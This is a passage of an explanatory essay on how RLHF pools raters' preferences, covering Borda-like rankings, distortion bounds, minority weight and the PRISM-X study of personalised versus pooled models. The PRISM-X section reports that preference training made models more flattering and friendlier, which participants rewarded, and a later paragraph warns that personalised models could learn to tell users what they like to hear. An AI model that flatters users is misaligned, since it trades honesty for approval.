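Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this follows a general rule. If labels are unlimited, every pair is equally common and the reward model can give each answer any score, training with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks answers by their average win rate. This gives the same order as the Borda count, an election method that gives a voter's last choice 0 points, the next one 1 point, and so on. Here B gets 1 point from 60% of the raters and 2 points from the rest, an average of 1.4, while A averages 1.2.

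Real reward models don't meet these conditions because they score texts by shared features, but their rankings aren't necessarily fairer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues for reward models that score an answer as a weighted sum of its features. Such a model, when fitted with Bradley-Terry, can rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the second. Reweighting the loss can prevent this, according to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026).

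The latter paper also cites a proof that RLHF does follow the majority if a single rater labels each pair, though the majority on each pair is then just that rater's vote. In the example, drawing one random rater for each pair would put A first 36% of the time and B first 40%. The rest of the time, each answer would win one comparison.

Near-duplicate answers can also change the result. Adding a lightly reworded copy of C would raise B's average win rate to 80% and leave A's at 60%. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding such copies can change the rewards the standard method learns, and saw the same effect in a test with AI raters. Their remedy handles duplicates by giving less weight to answers that resemble others in the dataset, but a developer still has to decide which distinct answers to include.

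### Compromise or mistake

Whether B is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people feel, which their choices don't reveal. Let utility be how much a person values an answer, from 0 to 1. Both of these cases fit the rankings in the example:

| Case | Majority's utility for A and B | Minority's utility for A and B | Average for A | Average for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B is a close second | 1 and 0.9 | 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
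| B is a distant second | 1 and 0.1 | 0 and 1 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The comparisons are identical in both cases, but B is a good compromise in the first and a loss on average in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda-like pooling favours broadly acceptable answers, which could be one reason chatbots feel like "the safe average".

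Pooling ratings can also hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and badly harms those who need the money. But the researchers warn that giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

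### Bounds on the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of pooling as

distortion = highest average utility a model could reach / average utility of the trained model

and look for the worst value over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the value they could have had. Each person in their analysis chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry curve, with s times the difference in utility as the reward gap. The number s describes how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If each rater makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

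(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

That is 1.08 for s = 1, 2.5 for s = 5 and 5.0 for s = 10. The worst case gets worse as raters become more reliable. Raters who sometimes pick the answer they value less do so mostly when two answers are close, so their inconsistency shows how strong their preference is. If raters always pick the answer they value more, their choices show only how they rank the answers.

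A simple example shows where the loss comes from. With s = 5, suppose 20% of people value answer A at 1 and all others at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and all others at 0.1. The first group picks A 99% of the time and the second 38%, so A wins about half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with one another. A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08, but collecting one comparison per person can't identify A, no matter how many people take part. A method that tracked several choices by the same person might identify it, but most preference datasets discard the record of which choices came from the same person.

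RLHF can do worse than this floor. Without a limit on how far the model moves from its starting point, its worst-case distortion is at least about twice the floor when s is large, and at most the square of the floor (6.4 for s = 5). With a limit, the worst case grows exponentially with s. In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, DPO has the same distortion. The reward model fits the most frequent comparisons best, but the choices of a language model that has to stay near its starting point may depend on less frequent ones. In the example with A, B and C, a model that almost never writes C at the start has to choose between A and B, the pair whose order C reversed.

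An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach the floor. It looks for the mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the example it would always write A, which beats both rivals. If B is a close second, that gives an average utility of 0.60 where 0.94 was possible. A method can therefore have the best worst-case guarantee and still do worse than RLHF in a particular case. These bounds don't measure how much value any deployed model loses.

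### How much weight a minority gets

The strength of the KL penalty also affects how often the model gives the answer a minority prefers. Without C, a model that starts by writing A and B equally often ends up writing A 98% of the time at β = 0.1, so the answer preferred by 40% of the raters appears 2% of the time. At β = 1, the model writes A 60% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it.

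Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a general version of the proportional case. They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, that users ask the same kinds of question as the raters saw, and that the model picks between two answers with the probabilities its reward scores imply. Under these assumptions, each person benefits as much on average from pooled RLHF as from a system that answers every request by drawing a rater at random and following that rater's choice. A group's weight is its share of the labels, so someone who labels 500 pairs has ten times the weight of someone who labels 50.

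Under this random-rater rule, people who choose consistently can't gain by lying about their preferences, but they can if the model always writes the highest-scoring answer, which is why Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of an incentive to misreport. If the 60% in the first example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also estimated the preferences of 2,387 raters from Community Alignment and calculated how well each rater would fare under different ways of combining those preferences. Pooled RLHF and a rule that maximised average utility both left some raters worse off than picking between answers at random. Guaranteeing every rater a minimum utility removed this harm but lowered the average, mostly because of a small number of raters. The calculations used 15 traits of the answers, and the researchers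 did not train a language model for them.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, then used DPO to train seven models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings.

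The difference was larger for emotional awareness, relative to the overall effect of training. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', while training on everyone's ratings raised the score by only 0.083. GPT-4o-mini scored all the answers, so both results depend on how it scores toxicity and emotional awareness.

### PRISM-X

If pooling ratings serves individuals badly, people should like a model trained on their own ratings much more than one trained on everyone's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the people who had supplied the ratings. 1,500 people from 75 countries gave PRISM about 46 ratings each in 2023. Two years later, 530 of them returned to try the resulting models without knowing which was which. Of these, 92% agreed that their 2023 description of how AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

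Each participant compared four models:

- **"Base":** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no training on PRISM.
- **Pooled:** the same model after DPO on everyone's ratings.
- **Personal:** the same model after a version of DPO that also learns a short code for each participant, equivalent to ten tokens, and places it before the prompt.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters and a written description of the participant, based on either demographics alone or a GPT-4o summary of past preferences as well.

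In each of four conversations, participants wrote an opening message, picked the best of the four replies, and then continued talking to all the models before rating them from 0 to 100.

| Model | Share of first picks | Odds of a first pick, relative to "Base" | Final rating, relative to "Base" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Base" | 22.0% | 1 | 0 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 |
| Personal | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 |
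| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 |

Both kinds of training on ratings clearly helped, but the difference between them was marginal. The personal model's odds of a first pick were about 1.12 times the pooled model's, with a p-value of 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests. After the full conversations, the two didn't differ significantly in how often people ranked them first, but the personal model's final rating was 1.5 points higher, a small but significant difference.

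Despite its name, the "Base" model had already received preference training from Meta, so the odds of 1.31 and 1.46 measure only what PRISM's ratings added to earlier ratings. The total effect of human ratings could be much larger. However, the study had no control model trained on shuffled labels, so some of the gain may come from the rated texts rather than the raters' choices.

Length explains much of the effect. Opening replies averaged 355 characters for the two models trained on PRISM and 306 for "Base". Each extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds of a first pick, so the 49-character difference alone would predict about 1.25 times the odds. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personal model's lead over "Base" shrank but remained significant, and the pooled model's lead shrank more. As in RSI Arena, the adjustment may remove part of a real improvement.

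Training on the ratings also made the models more flattering, by 0.50 on a ten-point scale scored by GPT-5.4. Attempts to befriend the user rose by 0.63 and specific detail by 0.46. Participants rewarded all three. With length held constant, an extra point of flattery was associated with a final rating 2.25 points higher, and an extra point of specificity with a rating 4.88 points higher. The rise in specificity would therefore predict a gain of about 2.2 points, and the rise in flattery about 1.1. These are correlations, but they suggest that the models learned both useful specificity and flattery that people may later regret.

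Kirk and colleagues had expected pooling to do more harm, because PRISM's participants want contradictory things. They suggest that people's preferences overlap a good deal. The pooled model may also personalise its answers without being designed to, since people who ask about similar subjects may like similar answers. 46 ratings may also be too few to learn one person's taste. The study reports averages, so its results would hardly change if the pooled model served a few people very badly.

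### What raters are for

Whether a group has too little influence depends on why developers ask people for ratings at all. The three roles that Steve Coyne distinguishes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (extension, evidence and authority) imply different tests, and evidence can concern either facts or a community's views:

| Role of raters | Ratings have too little influence if | In the example with A, B and C |
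| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | the model departs from what the designers want | raters who disagree with the designers should have no effect |
| Evidence about facts | the model ignores the people who know more | B should win if it is the correct dose of a drug and the 40% are doctors |
| Evidence about a community's views | the model misjudges how opinion is divided | predicting that B beats A 58% of the time is an error |
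| Authority | a group has less say than a fair procedure would give it | an unpopular answer C should not decide the winner |

OpenAI treated raters as an extension of its staff when it made InstructGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they screened applicants partly by how often the applicants agreed with the researchers' labels. If dissenting raters had little influence on InstructGPT, the process worked as intended. Coyne treats the judgements of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had looser instructions, as evidence. Discarding the ratings of a minority of these workers could lose information about harms that the majority doesn't notice.

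Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their choices. Neither company met both conditions. Giving each rater equal influence, which Shapley values could measure, is mainly a goal when raters are meant to have this authority. A company that claims public authority for its ratings but removes raters who disagree with its staff shifts responsibility to people who had no power.

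Coyne recommends a separate rating process for each quality. Designers would settle matters of tone, knowledgeable raters would check medical doses, and a representative group would decide how to handle political controversy. Coyne accepts that this leaves open how to weigh the results against one another. People may also disagree about which process a question belongs to. For example, Coyne would have the representative group decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election, even though who won is a matter of fact.

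### Personalisation and pluralistic methods

Developers can avoid some of these conflicts by having the model give different people different answers. If half of users want only A and the other half want only B, any policy that treats all users alike satisfies them half the time on average. A model with access to each user's group can satisfy everyone. For example, an AI college adviser with access to a student's family income could mention the Pell Grant only to those who might qualify.

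In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend Nash learning to groups. Their method learns one policy that takes a user's groups into account, and guarantees each group the same worst-case distortion that Nash learning guarantees the population. They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on traits such as age and coffee expertise. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with their method, 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffee was chosen at random. Ordinary Nash learning therefore served some group worse than random choice did, even though it served the population better. They picked the groups after seeing some of the data, and choosing among four coffees is far simpler than writing an answer.

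Other pluralistic methods keep one model but preserve more of the disagreement during training. Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of one number, and tested this on HH-RLHF's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. On prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. They tested only reward models, not a chatbot trained on them.

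Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for keeping only unanimous cases. Keeping every rating also provides more training examples, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, even though it gives one label per answer, as a majority vote does. Lower toxicity doesn't show that minorities were better represented.

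Personalisation is less useful when an answer affects other people. Two patients can't each have their own rule for allocating one kidney, so someone still has to combine their preferences. A user's taste also isn't evidence about the right medical dose. A model tuned to one person's ratings could also learn to tell that person what they like to hear, and PRISM-X shows that people reward flattery.

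People in the same group often disagree, so groups are a crude substitute for individuals. In the data from Ali and colleagues, agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Learning about individuals requires personal data, and people care how a company gets it. On average, PRISM-X's participants rated the acceptability of methods that use explicit ratings or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat history.

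Much of the published evidence for personalisation comes from simulated users, which predict individuals poorly. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile. It identified the participant's favourite of the four models 40% of the time when it read the participant's own conversations, and 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself. Guessing would give 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users put the models in nearly the right order overall, so they may be adequate for comparing models on average, but personalisation requires predicting what each person prefers.
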